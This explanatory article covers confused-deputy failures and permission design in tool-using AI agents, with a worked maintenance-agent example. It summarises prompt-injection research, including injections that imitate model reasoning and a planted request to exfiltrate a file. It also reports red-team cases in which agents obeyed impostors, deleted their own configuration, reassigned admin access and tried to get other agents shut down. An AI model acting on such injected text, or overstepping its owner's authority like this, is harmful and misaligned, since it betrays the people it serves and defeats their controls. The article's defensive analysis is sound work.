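# Confused-deputy failures and permission design in tool-using AI agents

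## What a confused deputy is, and why AI agents become one

A confused deputy is a program that ends up using its own permissions to do something for another party that the party had no permission to do. This can happen without a break-in, because the program has the permissions it needs to pass the access checks when it carries out the request. The term dates from a 1988 essay about a compiler on a timesharing computer, a case that shows most of the problem without any AI. Security researchers now also use it for AI agents, which are language models joined to software that lets them call tools and act over many steps. An agent can often read files, send mail, change code and restart servers. It also takes requests from several sources at once, and all of them reach the model as text. Whoever designs the agent's permissions has to decide whose requests may lead to which actions.

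### The compiler that overwrote the billing file

Norm Hardy calls his story in *The Confused Deputy* (1988) nearly true, with inessential details changed. He dates the events to about 1977 at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare kept its Fortran compiler in a system directory called SYSX. A user who ran the compiler could name a file to receive debugging output, and the compiler would write to it using the user's own permissions. Later the staff had the compiler collect statistics on which language features people used and write them to (SYSX)STAT, a file name fixed in the program. To allow this, they marked the compiler with a "home files licence", which let it write to files in SYSX.

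SYSX also held the company's billing information, in a file named (SYSX)BILL. A user learned that name and gave it to the compiler as the file for debugging output. The compiler passed the name to the operating system to open the file for writing, and the operating system allowed it because the compiler had a home files licence. The compiler then overwrote the billing records with debugging output.

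Every check in that sequence worked as designed. The user had the right to run the compiler, the compiler had the right to write in SYSX, and the billing file was in SYSX. But Tymshare's staff had given the compiler that right so it could record statistics, and they intended debugging output to go only where the user could already write. The request to open a file didn't record whether the compiler was using its own authority or the user's, so the system accepted the request if either one covered it. Hardy's diagnosis is that the compiler had authority from two sources and no way to keep them apart.

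Hardy finds a problem with each of the obvious repairs. The compiler could refuse any file outside the user's own directory, but people have good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could refuse anything in SYSX, but some users legitimately write there, and the directory did not exist when the programmers wrote that part of the code. A list of sensitive files would need updating every time someone added one. The debugging code was correct when it was written, and it became wrong when somebody granted a permission for an unrelated purpose. Tymshare added a system call for "switching hats", which let the compiler specify whose authority it was using. With the user's authority, the attempt to open (SYSX)BILL would fail, as it should. But some applications needed more than two hats, and some permissions applied to things other than files.

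Many retellings shorten the story. *Capability Myths Demolished*, by Miller, Yee and Shapiro, gives the compiler write access to the billing file itself and acknowledges the simplification in a footnote. The longer version is more useful to someone reviewing permissions because it shows a licence that was too broad. The compiler needed to write only to the statistics file, (SYSX)STAT, but its licence covered the whole directory, including the billing file. Narrowing the licence to (SYSX)STAT would have protected the billing records but not the statistics, since, as Hardy points out, a user could still have named that file as the place for debugging output.

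### Access lists, ambient authority and capabilities

Tymshare's system controlled access the way most operating systems have since. Each resource has a list of who may use it. When a program names a resource, the system checks whether the program may use it, then allows or refuses the request. Miller and colleagues call this kind of authority ambient, meaning that the program exercises it without selecting it. Their example is opening a file on Unix, where the caller presents no credential with the request. They compare it to a door that has no key and opens for anyone who is allowed in.

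Under ambient authority, a program receives the name of a resource separately from the permission to use it. In Hardy's story, the user supplied the file's name, the staff supplied the permission, and the program used both when it opened the file.

A capability is an unforgeable reference that both identifies a resource and permits its use. In Hardy's preferred design, the compiler would hold one capability for the statistics file, and a user who wanted debugging output would supply a capability for the output file. A user who cannot write to the billing file has no capability for it to supply, so the attack cannot begin. Miller and colleagues call this property "no designation without authority". They add that holding separate keys for separate purposes is not enough, because a program that tries every key until one works is still a confused deputy.

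For a long time people in the field took it that capabilities solve the confused deputy problem outright. Rajani, Garg and Rezk, in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, checked the claim formally and found it only partly true. They built a very small programming language in which every piece of code runs with the authority of some principal (a person, organisation or program whose permissions a system can check) and every memory location has an owner. Then they gave what they believe to be the first formal definition of a program free of confused deputies. For each location an attacker wants to change, at least one of two things must hold:

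- the attacker's choices make no difference to what ends up there, or
- the attacker could have written the same value there directly.

If neither holds, some deputy did the attacker's writing.

Capabilities pass this test in the compiler case but fail it when the deputy already holds the reference and the attacker only influences how the deputy uses it. In one of the paper's examples, privileged code copies a value from a location the attacker can write to into one the attacker cannot, much as a web server might pass hostile input into a database. In another, privileged code writes either 41 or 42 to a protected location depending on a true-or-false flag that the attacker controls, so the attacker chooses the result without handing over any reference.

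Rajani and colleagues prove that capabilities are enough to prevent confused-deputy failures if the privileged code never starts out with a reference to any protected location the attacker is interested in. They concede that conditions this strong make the language useless for nearly all practical purposes. Full provenance tracking prevents every such failure in their language. The system labels each value according to the least trusted principal who influenced it, including by affecting which branch the program took, and refuses to write a low-trust value to a protected location. Tracking only direct copying has less runtime overhead but, like capabilities, requires some restrictions on the program. An exception called endorsement covers cases where an outsider is meant to have some effect, such as a compiler that charges by program size and so has to let the customer influence the bill.

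These theorems cover memory writes in a toy language, so they aren't results about language models. Still, the flag example resembles an agent more than the compiler example does. An agent that can deploy software already has that ability, so a stranger's text only needs to influence whether the agent uses it.

### What changes when the deputy is a language model

An agent has two parts. The model produces text. The harness is the ordinary software around the model, which assembles its input, runs its tools and enforces permissions. When the model wants something done it emits a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and gives its arguments. The harness carries out the call and adds the result to the model's next input. Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, write one step of this as

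a<sub>t</sub> ~ f( · | p, Tr<sub>t−1</sub>, M<sub>t</sub> )

The model f samples its next action a<sub>t</sub> given the user's prompt p, the trajectory Tr<sub>t−1</sub> of earlier actions and their results, and a stored memory M<sub>t</sub>. A web page that the agent fetched three steps ago is part of the trajectory, so it can affect the next action just as the user's prompt can. The formula doesn't distinguish instructions in the prompt from information on the page.

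Prompt injection exploits this by placing text in material the agent reads, which the model follows as an instruction even though the text's author has no authority to give one. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (Hegelich, Sarhan and colleagues, 2026) applies Hardy's idea of two masters to prompt injection. One master is the person who installed the agent, and the other is whatever document or tool description the agent last retrieved. Hardy's compiler had a fixed list of masters, but an agent that browses the web or reads mail gets a new one with every page or message.

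An AI agent system can also divide the roles more finely than Hardy's example, which had a user, a program and a file. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, points out that there may be four separate parties: the component that chooses the action, the user who asked for the task, the software that holds the credentials and the service that receives the request. That service receives a valid credential but no information about the reason for the call.

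Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, read the public source code of three common development kits, LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, and found that by default none of them checks a call and its values against a policy before running it. A tool for changing a payout account will accept any well-formed account number. All three kits do let a developer choose which tools the model can see. (He calls this capability gating, which has little to do with capabilities in Hardy's sense.) In his demonstration, he used a fixed model output containing a call to redirect a merchant's payouts to an attacker's account, and LangChain's normal path carried out the call on a mock payment system.

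Mellafe Zuvic is an independent researcher with his own tool to promote, and he tested no live service, so the audit is evidence about defaults, not about what companies run. He also reports testing 27 models in a sandbox with injected instructions disguised as part of the user's task. The cheaper models attempted the unauthorised call in about 60% of trials on average and the flagships in about 19%, and at least one flagship never did. Better models attempt the call less often, but the default path still has no check to stop it when they do.

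### A maintenance agent with five inputs

Suppose a software company runs an agent that maintains its main product. The agent's owner is an engineer who is allowed to deploy that product. The harness holds credentials for four actions: reading the server logs, opening a pull request (a proposed code change that someone reviews before it takes effect), sending email outside the company, and deploying to production. The agent receives input through five channels.

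| Channel | What arrives | Whose words it can contain |
|---|---|---|
| Owner's chat | Messages typed at the moment | The owner's, plus anything the owner pastes in |
| Nightly job | A standing instruction, which the owner saved earlier and a scheduler starts each night | The owner's, then whatever the agent reads while doing the job |
| Build-system webhook | An automatic HTTP request sent when a build finishes or fails | The build system's, plus commit messages and titles from outside contributors |
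| Support mailbox | Email from customers | Anyone's |
| Another agent | Messages from a triage agent that may read logs and do nothing else | The triage agent's, plus whatever it has read |

The arrangement is ordinary, and each permission is there because the owner wants the agent to fix failing builds, ship the fix and tell the customer who reported the fault. But one harness holds all four credentials, and text from any of the five channels can reach the model that chooses which credential to use. This is ambient authority in Miller and colleagues' sense, unless the harness ties each action to a channel.

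### The condition in notation and in words

Gallo (2026), in *Proof-of-Continuity*, defines the confused deputy in a form that fits both the compiler and the maintenance agent. Let U be the requester and D the deputy. Write (o, r) for an operation o on a resource r, and Priv(X) for the set of such pairs that X has permission for. A confused deputy occurs when

1. (o, r) ∉ Priv(U),
2. (o, r) ∈ Priv(D),
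3. U sends D a request, and
4. D executes (o, r) as a consequence of that request.

In words, the requester lacks the permission, the deputy has it, and the deputy uses it because of the request. Suppose U is the triage agent, D is the maintenance agent, and the pair (o, r) is deployment to production. If the triage agent sends a message saying that a release is ready, and the maintenance agent deploys it because of that message, all four lines hold. The triage agent has gained the effect of a permission nobody gave it, which security researchers call privilege escalation. Rajani and colleagues class every confused deputy attack as an instance of privilege escalation.

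Ordinary access control leaves out the fourth line. Gallo proves that a check based only on the permission, and not on what caused the action, must return the same verdict for any two uses of that permission. A deployment requested by the owner and one requested in a customer's email use the same credential on the same server, so a rule that checks only the credential and the server cannot allow one and refuse the other.

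Taken literally, though, the four lines also cover harmless cases. Running Hardy's compiler caused it to write to the statistics file, where the user had no permission to write, but nobody would call that an attack. Gallo narrows the definition by asking what the requester had the right to cause, whether or not the requester could do it directly. A customer of a payment service has no access to the bank's systems but does have the right to cause a payment, so the transfer is legitimate delegation. The write to the statistics file is excluded because it is the compiler's own housekeeping. The definition then covers only requests that point the deputy at a target and cause an action there that the requester had no right to cause.

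That repaired wording still requires the request to pick out the target. This makes it narrower than the definition in Rajani and colleagues, which also covers the fixed location that ends up holding 41 or 42. For agents, the broader definition seems better. A company usually has a single production environment, so an email can lead the agent to deploy a bad version without naming the environment.

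### An under-privileged user, or an outsider's text

Two rather different situations go by the name of confused deputy in writing about agents.

In one kind of confused-deputy failure, an authenticated user with few permissions benefits from the agent's broader ones. Siu and colleagues give the example of an employee who asks an agent to show everyone's salaries. The employee has no access to the personnel database, but the agent has access for administrative work and answers the request. In their notation, R is the set of permitted accesses, and the condition for this failure is (s<sub>user</sub>, s<sub>target</sub>) ∉ R while (s<sub>agent</sub>, s<sub>target</sub>) ∈ R. The request really does come from the employee, and the agent's mistake is to act with its own permissions instead of the employee's.

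In the other situation, the authenticated user is allowed to take the action but never asked for it. For example, an agent is tidying a support mailbox for its owner when it reads a customer's email telling it to send the latest server logs to an outside address, and it sends them. The owner has permission to read logs and send email. The customer, who has neither permission, got the agent to use the owner's permissions through text the owner may never see.

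Siu and colleagues reserve "confused deputy" for cases where the instruction comes from an authenticated user with too few permissions. They classify an outsider's text as indirect prompt injection if it contains an instruction from a source the system has not authenticated and the resulting action does not serve the user's task. An instruction from an unauthenticated source is therefore not an injection if following it serves that task. If a user asks an agent to follow a recipe from a website, the instruction to bake at 350°F comes from a stranger, but the user wants the agent to follow it. The same is true of a customer's email that says which log entry shows the fault.

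Most of the other accounts apply the term more loosely. Surapani and colleagues describe injection as a variant of the confused deputy in which untrusted content gains the human user's authority. Mellafe Zuvic describes it as the classic pattern. *Silent Egress* (2026), a study of agents that leak data after reading web pages, also treats the page as the less privileged party but notes a difference from Hardy's case. There, it was unclear which principal the compiler was serving, whereas with a web page it is unclear what the principal intended, because the agent cannot reliably distinguish the user's request to fetch a page from instructions inside the page.

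Part of this disagreement is about who counts as U. If U is the author of the email, all four of Gallo's lines hold for the outsider's text too, so the broad usage is defensible. Its drawback is that it covers two situations that call for different checks. Suppose the harness allows an action only if the authenticated user and the agent both have permission for it. The salary request now fails, but the email about the logs still works, because the authenticated user is the owner, who may do everything the email asks. For the same reason, an agent that runs with exactly its owner's permissions and serves nobody else can never give an under-privileged user anything extra, yet it remains fully open to text from outsiders.

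Gallo's rule helps with some of this because it limits an action to the permissions that came with the original request, rather than all the permissions the requester holds. An agent told only to summarise a document is not permitted to delete files, whatever the document contains. The rule protects less when the task itself includes the dangerous permission. If the owner's nightly instruction is to deploy whenever the tests pass, and a line planted in the logs leads the agent to deploy at the wrong moment, the deployment is still within the task's permissions.

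For the maintenance agent, the triage agent is an authenticated requester with few permissions, and the support mailbox is a source of outsiders' text. The triage agent can also become a source of outsiders' text if a customer's words steer it. Its message to the maintenance agent then comes from an authenticated sender with too few permissions, but conveys the instructions of a customer who has none. *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines* (2026) describes a compromised low-privilege agent that forges a message, which a higher-privilege agent accepts as legitimate and acts on.

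The build-system webhook has a similar split. The harness can correctly verify that the request came from the build system, but the commit message inside may come from a contributor nobody at the company has met. Surapani and colleagues therefore recommend keeping separate records of who passed authority to whom and where content came from, and checking both at each tool call. For the webhook, the authority record leads to the build system and the content record leads to the contributor. A harness that stores only "received from build system" has no record of the contributor when the model proposes a deployment.

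## Recording where each input came from

A harness needs an input's origin to determine whether the input may lead to an action. It can record this in an origin label, which lists the channel the input came through and its authenticated sender. The model's input already contains markers that look like origin labels, but they are weaker evidence of where an input came from.

### One sequence of text

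A language model reads a single sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes this sequence as containing system instructions, user messages, retrieved pages and the model's own reasoning. Software divides the sequence with role markers, which are tags that label the text after them as coming from the system, the user, the model or a tool. Developers train models to follow commands in user text and to treat tool output as information.

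The application decides which marker each message gets. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published rules for how its models should behave, lets developers send any sequence of messages, even "assistant" messages that the model never wrote. It defines the user role as covering what end users write and as a "catch-all" for other data. A user marker may therefore label a sentence the owner typed or a build log that fit no other role. There are also too few roles to distinguish every source. In the maintenance agent, build events, customer email and messages from the triage agent could all arrive marked as tool output.

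The harness can record the source of each input separately when it arrives, before the model reads it. The wording of a customer's email can't change that record, and ordinary code can check it when the model later proposes a tool call. A marker in the model's input only works if the model interprets it correctly, and text that imitated a system marker has already misled a browser agent.

Siu and colleagues use the instruction to delete the file with ID 13 to show why the wording of a request can't replace the record. The same words can be a user's routine cleanup or an attacker's sabotage, depending on who sent them. Their framework divides sources into authenticated and unauthenticated ones at each time step, so a user who logs out moves from one group to the other. It also names two functions that a full check would need:

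- source attribution, which gives the origin of each input, and
- instruction attribution, which identifies the inputs containing the instruction that the model followed when it produced an action.

Siu and colleagues offer these as theoretical requirements and accept that perfect versions may not exist. Origin labels provide much of source attribution, because the harness handles every input before it reaches the model. Instruction attribution is harder, because it has to be inferred from a neural network's behaviour. The harness can at least record which labelled inputs were in the model's context when it proposed the action. Limits on what untrusted text can cause use that record.

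### Six origins to tell apart

The harness can verify something different about each of these origins, so each needs its own label.

- Text typed into the agent's own interface: the harness knows which account is logged in, but it can't tell whether the user wrote the words or pasted them.
- A message from a remote chat service: the harness knows the account ID that the service reports, and relies on the service to have authenticated the account.
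- A scheduled job: nobody is sending anything at that moment, so the label has to name the person who saved the standing instruction and the version they saved.
- A webhook: the harness can verify which system sent the request.
- A tool result: the harness knows which tool it called and with what arguments, but a mailbox or web page can return anyone's text.
- A message from another agent: the harness can verify the sending agent's credential, while the words may derive from anything that agent has read.

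Scheduled jobs and saved files are the easiest inputs to mislabel, because their text can change after the owner approves it. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) studied agents running on OpenClaw, an open-source framework that connects a model to chat, memory, tools and a scheduler. By default, OpenClaw starts a turn every 30 minutes and prompts the agent to work through a checklist file. The agents could edit any of their own files, including their operating instructions. Once an agent rewrites a file, a label naming the owner as its author is wrong.

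In one of their cases, a researcher who did not own the agent persuaded it to write a "constitution" with him for its chat server. The agent saved a link to the document in its memory file. The researcher, who could still edit the document, later added rules to it. When someone prompted the agent to consult those rules, it removed people from the server and tried to get other agents to shut down. Because the agent's own memory file linked to text that someone else controlled, a harness would have needed to label the document again each time it fetched it.

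### How Claude Code channels check the sender

Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent, which people usually run in a terminal. A feature called channels, still a research preview, lets outside events reach a session that is already open. Anthropic's *Channels reference* describes a channel as a small server that Claude Code starts on the same machine. A failed build would reach the model like this:

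1. The build system sends an HTTP request to the channel server.
2. The channel server passes the body of the request to Claude Code, with optional details such as a severity or a run number.
3. Claude Code wraps the body in a channel tag and adds the details as attributes. It sets one attribute, called source, from the channel server's configured name.
4. The event joins a queue, and the model reads it on its next turn.

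According to Anthropic's user guide, the source attribute for an installed plugin holds the plugin's full name. Claude Code sets this value, so whoever writes the build alert can't choose it. The channel server fills in the other attributes, so they are only as reliable as that server. If the server copies a display name into a sender attribute, the model has only that name to identify the sender. For a bridge to a chat service, the source attribute identifies only the bridge, and a hundred people may be able to write through it.

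The channel server therefore has to check the sender before it passes a message on. Anthropic warns that without this check, anyone who can reach the server can send text to the model. Its recommended code compares the sender's ID with a list of allowed senders and silently drops messages from everyone else. Those messages never reach the model, so the protection doesn't depend on the model's judgment.

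A chat message has one ID for its sender and another for the chat it was posted in, and Anthropic tells developers to check the sender's. If the owner of the maintenance agent instead allowed all messages from a team chat room by checking the room's ID, everyone in the room, including a contractor added last week, could put text into a session that holds the owner's permissions. A developer who tests only in a one-to-one chat would miss the mistake, because checking either ID there admits the same person.

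On Telegram and Discord, a new user gets onto the list by pairing. The user sends the bot a message, the bot replies with a code, and the user approves the code inside their own Claude Code session. The server then stores the sender's platform ID. A stranger can request a code too, but cannot approve it without access to the session. The iMessage channel instead looks up the user's own addresses in the machine's Messages database and lets those through, and the user adds other people by handle. Anyone on the list can also answer permission prompts remotely.

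The sample code in the reference trusts the sender's name without verifying it. It reads the name from a plain request header and accepts the value "dev". If a developer exposed the sample to a network unchanged, any program that could reach the server could pass the check by sending that header. According to a comment in the code, a real bridge would check the platform's user ID.

If several events arrive while the model is busy, Claude Code delivers them together on the next turn, and any of them may have influenced the tool call that follows. The harness therefore needs to store the origin of every event rather than one origin per turn. Anthropic recommends separate sessions for independent event streams that should run concurrently, which would also keep their origins separate.

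All of this comes from Anthropic's documentation, which describes the intended behaviour but doesn't report tests of it. Sender checks also don't cover the content of an allowed message, such as a stranger's email forwarded by an allowed colleague. OpenClaw warns in its documentation that "the content itself is a threat surface, not just the sender".

### Authenticating a system, an account or a person

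A valid secret on the build-system webhook authenticates the build system, but not the contributor whose commit message the event contains.

The build system may include the contributor's account name in the event. If the build system authenticated the contributor, the name can be good evidence, but the harness should record that it received the name second-hand. The commit message is weaker evidence because the contributor can write anything there, including a claim to be the owner. One webhook can therefore contain a status the build system generated, an account name it authenticated, and free text it only passed along. If the harness gave the whole event a single label, it would trust the free text as much as the build system's own output.

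A chat platform authenticates whoever logs in, and the account ID it reports is usually the best evidence the harness can get of who sent a message. An ID on the allowed list still doesn't prove that the owner sent the message, since a thief who takes over the account sends messages with the same ID. For a scheduled job, the scheduler can prove that it started the job, but the owner may have saved the instruction months earlier. What that instruction still authorises is a separate question.

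### OpenAI's rules on which inputs carry authority

A model needs some rule for conflicting instructions, whatever the harness records. OpenAI calls its rule the chain of command, and OpenAI places it at the core of the *Model Spec*. The October 2025 edition gives these levels, from highest to lowest:

1. Root: fixed rules in the Spec that nobody can override.
2. System: rules set by OpenAI, in the Spec or in system messages.
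3. Developer: instructions from whoever builds the application.
4. User: instructions from end users.
5. Guideline: defaults that context alone can override.
6. No authority: tool messages, the model's own earlier messages, and quoted or untrusted text and media inside other messages.

The model should take instructions only from the Spec and the unquoted plain text of system, developer and user messages, unless a higher-level instruction delegates authority to another source. For example, a runbook full of commands has no authority unless the owner asks the agent to follow it.

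OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record a newer edition of the Spec, from 18 August 2026. The listed changes concern teenagers, false premises and the model's account of its own limits, plus small edits, and none mentions the authority levels.

Under these rules, the triage agent's message has no authority if the harness delivers it as a tool result, but the model should treat the same message as the user's instruction if the harness delivers it as plain text in the user role. The owner can cause the same problem by pasting a customer's email into the chat without quotation marks. The Spec provides a separate content type for untrusted text, and a harness should put outside material there even when the message around it comes from the owner.

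The chain of command also describes intended behaviour, and OpenAI acknowledges in the 2025 edition that its production models do not yet fully reflect the Spec.

### Whether models keep roles apart

A 2024 paper by Wallace and colleagues introduced the idea of training models to rank inputs by role and called the ranking an instruction hierarchy. Later work found the trained ranking fragile. Ye and colleagues cite 2025 studies by Zhang and colleagues and by Geng and colleagues, in which moving instructions from one role to another often left the output unchanged. They also cite Wang and colleagues, who found that fine-tuning a model to separate roles could teach it shortcuts, such as relying on text's position in the input.

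Tests of output can't show why the separation fails. The model may misjudge where text came from, or it may judge correctly and ignore the ranking. Ye and colleagues tried to find out by measuring what happens inside the model. They took passages of ordinary web text and wrapped each one in five different role markers. Then they trained a simple classifier to tell, from the model's internal activations, which marker a passage had. Because the passages were otherwise identical, the classifier could learn only the effect of the marker. For a token t with activation h<sub>t</sub>, they define

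Userness(t) = P(user | h<sub>t</sub>)

which is the probability the classifier assigns to the user role. They define similar scores for the other roles.

The main test used 200 real conversations and four open models with 20 to 120 billion parameters. The researchers marked users' messages as tool output, which should have brought Userness near zero in a model that relied on markers. Instead, average Userness stayed between 76% and 88%, and the score for the tool role never rose above 20%. In a smaller case study of one conversation about gardening, text in the style of the model's own reasoning scored 85% as reasoning with the correct markers, 83% with no markers, and 85% when all the text was marked as the user's.

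The scores also predicted what agents did. In 1,000 trials, an agent had to summarise a web page that contained a planted request to send out a private file. The request stayed the same, but the text around it varied to suggest different sources. The agent sent the file in 2% of trials in the lowest-Userness group and 70% in the highest.

In another test by Ye and colleagues, ordinary injections succeeded in 0–2% of attempts against most of the models and 26% against one. Success rose to 56–70% when the page also imitated the model's reasoning. They conclude that models resist familiar attacks by recognising their wording and do not reliably recognise where text comes from.

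That conclusion is best supported for the four open models, because the researchers could examine their activations. With the closed models they attacked, from OpenAI's GPT-5 family, they could see only the output, and OpenAI has since released newer models. For someone designing permissions, the cause matters less than the range from 2% to 70%. The same request reached the agent through the same channel each time, and much of the variation came from cues that an outsider can write.

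Ye and colleagues also found that text registered less and less as system text the further it was from the start of the input, and that adding system markers did not reverse this. A note naming the owner near the end of a long system prompt may therefore carry less weight than its system role suggests. Ye and colleagues also say that it might be possible to detect attacks by comparing the role a text should have with the role the model's activations indicate. An origin label could supply the correct role, but the harness would also need access to those activations.

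### Agents that took orders from people who were not their owners

*Agents of Chaos* studies agents that have to work out for themselves who is in charge. Over two weeks, twenty AI researchers interacted with six agents on two Discord chat servers and by email, and many tried to make them fail. Four agents ran on the model Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had an owner, unrestricted use of the command line on its own virtual machine, and no limits on its tools. Shapira and colleagues wanted to show that serious failures exist and did not try to estimate how often they occur.

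The agents carried out most requests from people who were not their owners, as long as the requests didn't look harmful. Two of them listed, created and transferred files for a researcher with no authority over them. Another agent gave a different researcher, who had claimed to be in a hurry, a file listing 124 emails, most of which had nothing to do with him, and later the full text of nine. When the same researcher asked the two agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 to move a file, one refused and the other complied.

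In another test, a researcher changed his Discord display name to match the owner's. When he tried this in the channel where he had already made suspicious requests, the agent detected that his user ID had not changed and refused. He then opened a new private channel under the same false name. There the agent had no history of the earlier conversation and treated him as the owner. At his request, it deleted its memory and configuration files, changed its name and reassigned administrative access.

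Discord keeps a user's ID constant when the display name changes, and the agent had used that fact in one channel but not in the other. Shapira and colleagues suggest putting the owner's ID in the agent's instructions so that it is available in every channel. That should help, but the model would still have to compare the IDs itself. If the harness compared them before delivering a message, the check would work the same way in a new channel.

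Two agents did better when a researcher emailed them from his own address, claimed to be their owner and said that an impostor had taken over the owner's accounts. Both correctly refused to follow him. But they checked his story by messaging the owner's Discord account to ask whether the owner still controlled it, and accepted the answer as proof. This check could not have detected the theft that the email described, because a thief who controlled the account would have given the same answer. The agents also left a genuine owner no way to recover control after losing an account.

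Shapira and colleagues attribute many of these failures to the lack of a "stakeholder model", meaning a reliable representation of whom the agent serves and what it owes to everyone else. OpenClaw named the owner in the system prompt but gave the model no way to verify the claim. The agents tended to satisfy whoever was speaking most urgently, recently or forcefully. An origin label can stop a stranger from becoming the owner by changing a name, though it doesn't determine what the agent owes each person.

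### Origin records for the maintenance agent

For the maintenance agent, each record needs to keep the authenticated sender separate from the author of the words. It should also state how the harness verified the sender, so that a reviewer can distinguish a checked account ID from a name in a message. The records for the five inputs could look like this:

| Input | Authenticated sender, and how | Author of the words |
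|---|---|---|
| Owner's chat | The owner's account, by its login or fixed user ID | The owner for typed text; unknown for pasted text |
| Nightly job | The scheduler, by its internal credential | The owner, with the date and version of the saved instruction |
| Build-system webhook | The build system, by a shared secret | The build system for the status; the named contributor, as reported, for the commit message |
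| Support mailbox | The company's mail service, by the harness's own connection | Unverified, with the sender's address stored as a claim |
| Another agent | The triage agent, by its own credential | The triage agent, plus the origins of everything it had read |

The harness should divide an input when its parts have different authors. For example, a webhook with a build status and a commit message needs two entries, linked by an event number. Pasted text is harder to divide because the harness often receives it as part of the owner's message, with no record of who wrote it. The chat interface could provide a separate box for outside material or record when the owner pastes something.

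The nightly job starts with the owner's saved instruction, but the logs and pages it reads are tool results and get their own records, which shouldn't name the owner as the source. The job's record has to point to a copy of the instruction that the agent cannot edit. Otherwise, the agent could change the text later and the record would still name the owner as its author.

If the triage agent read a customer's email before writing to the maintenance agent, the triage agent's harness has to send the email's origin record along with the message, because the maintenance agent's harness can't recover that record from the wording. If the message arrives without the record, the maintenance agent's harness should record the triage agent as the sender and the original author as unknown.

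## Deciding what a scheduled job or webhook may authorise

An origin record can show that the scheduler started a job at 2 a.m. or that the build system reported a failure, but the harness must still determine what the agent may do in response. Nobody is giving the agent instructions at that moment, so any authority for the run has to come from something a person decided earlier.

### The event, the standing instruction and the payload

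An automated input can have up to three parts, which differ in how much authority they carry.

- The firing event shows only that a set time arrived or that a known system reported something.
- The standing instruction carries the authority of the person who saved it, within what that person could do and chose to allow. If an engineer who may not deploy saves "deploy every night", the words authorise no deployment.
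- The payload may contain anyone's words. The logs, issues and mail that the agent reads during the run need the same caution.

Suppose the maintenance agent receives a webhook about a failed build. The owner's standing instruction, saved last month, is to find the cause and open a pull request. The payload includes a commit message in which an outside contributor recommends releasing anyway. The owner's instruction authorises the pull request, but nothing authorises the release. The agent may still use the commit message to help work out what broke.

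A scheduled task in Claude Code, formerly called a routine, consists of a saved prompt, one or more code repositories and a set of connectors, which are links to services such as Slack or Google Drive. When a trigger fires, the session receives the saved prompt as its assignment. But Anthropic specifies that the trigger proves only that an authorised session on the user's account stored the prompt earlier. The prompt therefore can't serve as approval for an action during the run.

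An outside system can also start a task by calling a web address with a secret token, and it can send text with the call. Claude Code wraps that text in a label marking it as untrusted data and tells the model not to follow instructions in it unless the saved prompt says to. If someone steals the token, their text gets the same label. The label is still text that the model has to interpret, so it has the same weakness as role markers.

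### How old consent goes stale

Suppose the owner saved "deploy the main branch if the tests pass" in March. By October the scheduler has started the job about two hundred times, all on the consent given in March. The owner hasn't looked at tonight's build, and several things can make that consent a poor guide to what the owner would want now.

A scheduled job's task can change while its wording stays the same. An instruction written in March to deploy the main branch will also deploy a payment service added to that branch in June. The data the job reads can change too. A job that once read only the company's own error reports might start reading text from customers because a colleague connected the support form to the same log. The owner approved the job when no outsider could write to that log, and the job's settings don't show that this has changed.

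The author's role can also change. Anthropic offers a separate kind of routine for Claude in team chat channels, which keeps running after its creator leaves the organisation but stops if someone removes the creator from the channel. A company that uses these routines would need to include chat channels in its checklist for departing staff.

A harness can detect a change in the creator's role by checking their current permissions at the start of every run. OpenClaw does something like this for one setting. OpenClaw's *Automations* explains that a job can store a choice of access level for cybersecurity work, but the role and account permissions in force when the job runs still apply, and "saving a choice does not grant access". If an older version of OpenClaw doesn't recognise the setting, it quarantines the job rather than running it at another level.

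A change in the data is harder to catch because it often happens in a system the harness doesn't control. An end date on the consent helps because the owner has to review the job before renewing consent.

### Three positions on automated authority

The simplest design lets a triggered run do whatever its creator could do. Anthropic's team-chat routines work this way, with the same permissions as a typed request. Scheduling a request doesn't make it any less the creator's, since they could have typed it themselves at the same time. Reviewers also have only one set of permissions to check for each person. Under a tighter design, a job that turns out to need one more permission fails overnight, and a team tired of such failures may give the job a shared account with broad permissions.

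A person running a build can stop if it looks wrong, but a timer can only repeat the saved instructions. Letting a job inherit all of its creator's permissions also gives an outsider the most to gain, because anyone whose text steers the model can then do whatever the creator may do.

A second position treats automated input as information that authorises nothing. The agent can investigate and prepare work, then leave the result for a person. Even a fully successful injection then produces only a misleading draft. But the owner has to be there for every fix, which removes much of the reason for having a nightly job.

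This position also leaves out the standing instruction, which a person with real permissions saved. Taken literally, the position would stop the agent from reading the logs, since reading them needs permission too. Anyone who lets a triggered run read something has already accepted that a person can authorise some actions in advance.

Under the third position, the creator grants a narrow set of actions when setting up the trigger, and the grant has an end date. For example, they might let the nightly job read one product's logs and open pull requests in one repository until the end of the year. The creator is present during setup and can see what they are agreeing to. The harness can enforce the list in ordinary code because it consists of tools and permitted values. Text in the payload can then affect only the choices that the list leaves open.

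People who create jobs will sometimes guess wrong about which permissions a job needs. Someone who has to renew twenty permission grants every quarter may stop reading them. Even a short list of permissions can be dangerous if it includes deployment.

Even so, the third position fits the evidence best. It gives weight to the creator's decision but doesn't extend it to things the creator never considered, and it can treat payloads exactly as the second position does. Full inheritance is easiest to defend when the creator has few permissions and outsiders can't write anything the job reads.

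### OpenClaw's standing orders and hooks

The way OpenClaw asks owners to write instructions is close to the third position. Under its *Standing orders*, the owner states what a programme of work covers, what starts it, which actions need a person's sign-off and when the agent should stop and ask. A separate scheduled job sets the timing. In one sample order, the agent may restart a failed service on its own but must escalate if the restart fails twice.

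The main difference is that OpenClaw describes this authority as permanent. In a sample order for social media, the owner reviews every post for the first 30 days, after which posts have standing approval. That may be reasonable for an owner who has watched the agent work for a month, but the sample includes no end date for the approval.

The limits in a standing order are also text. OpenClaw recommends keeping these orders in a workspace file that it loads into the model's input for every session. An order not to send reports to outsiders works only if the model obeys it and the file stays intact, and the agents that Shapira and colleagues studied could edit their own operating instructions. If the harness left the email tool out of the job, the limit would hold whatever the model did.

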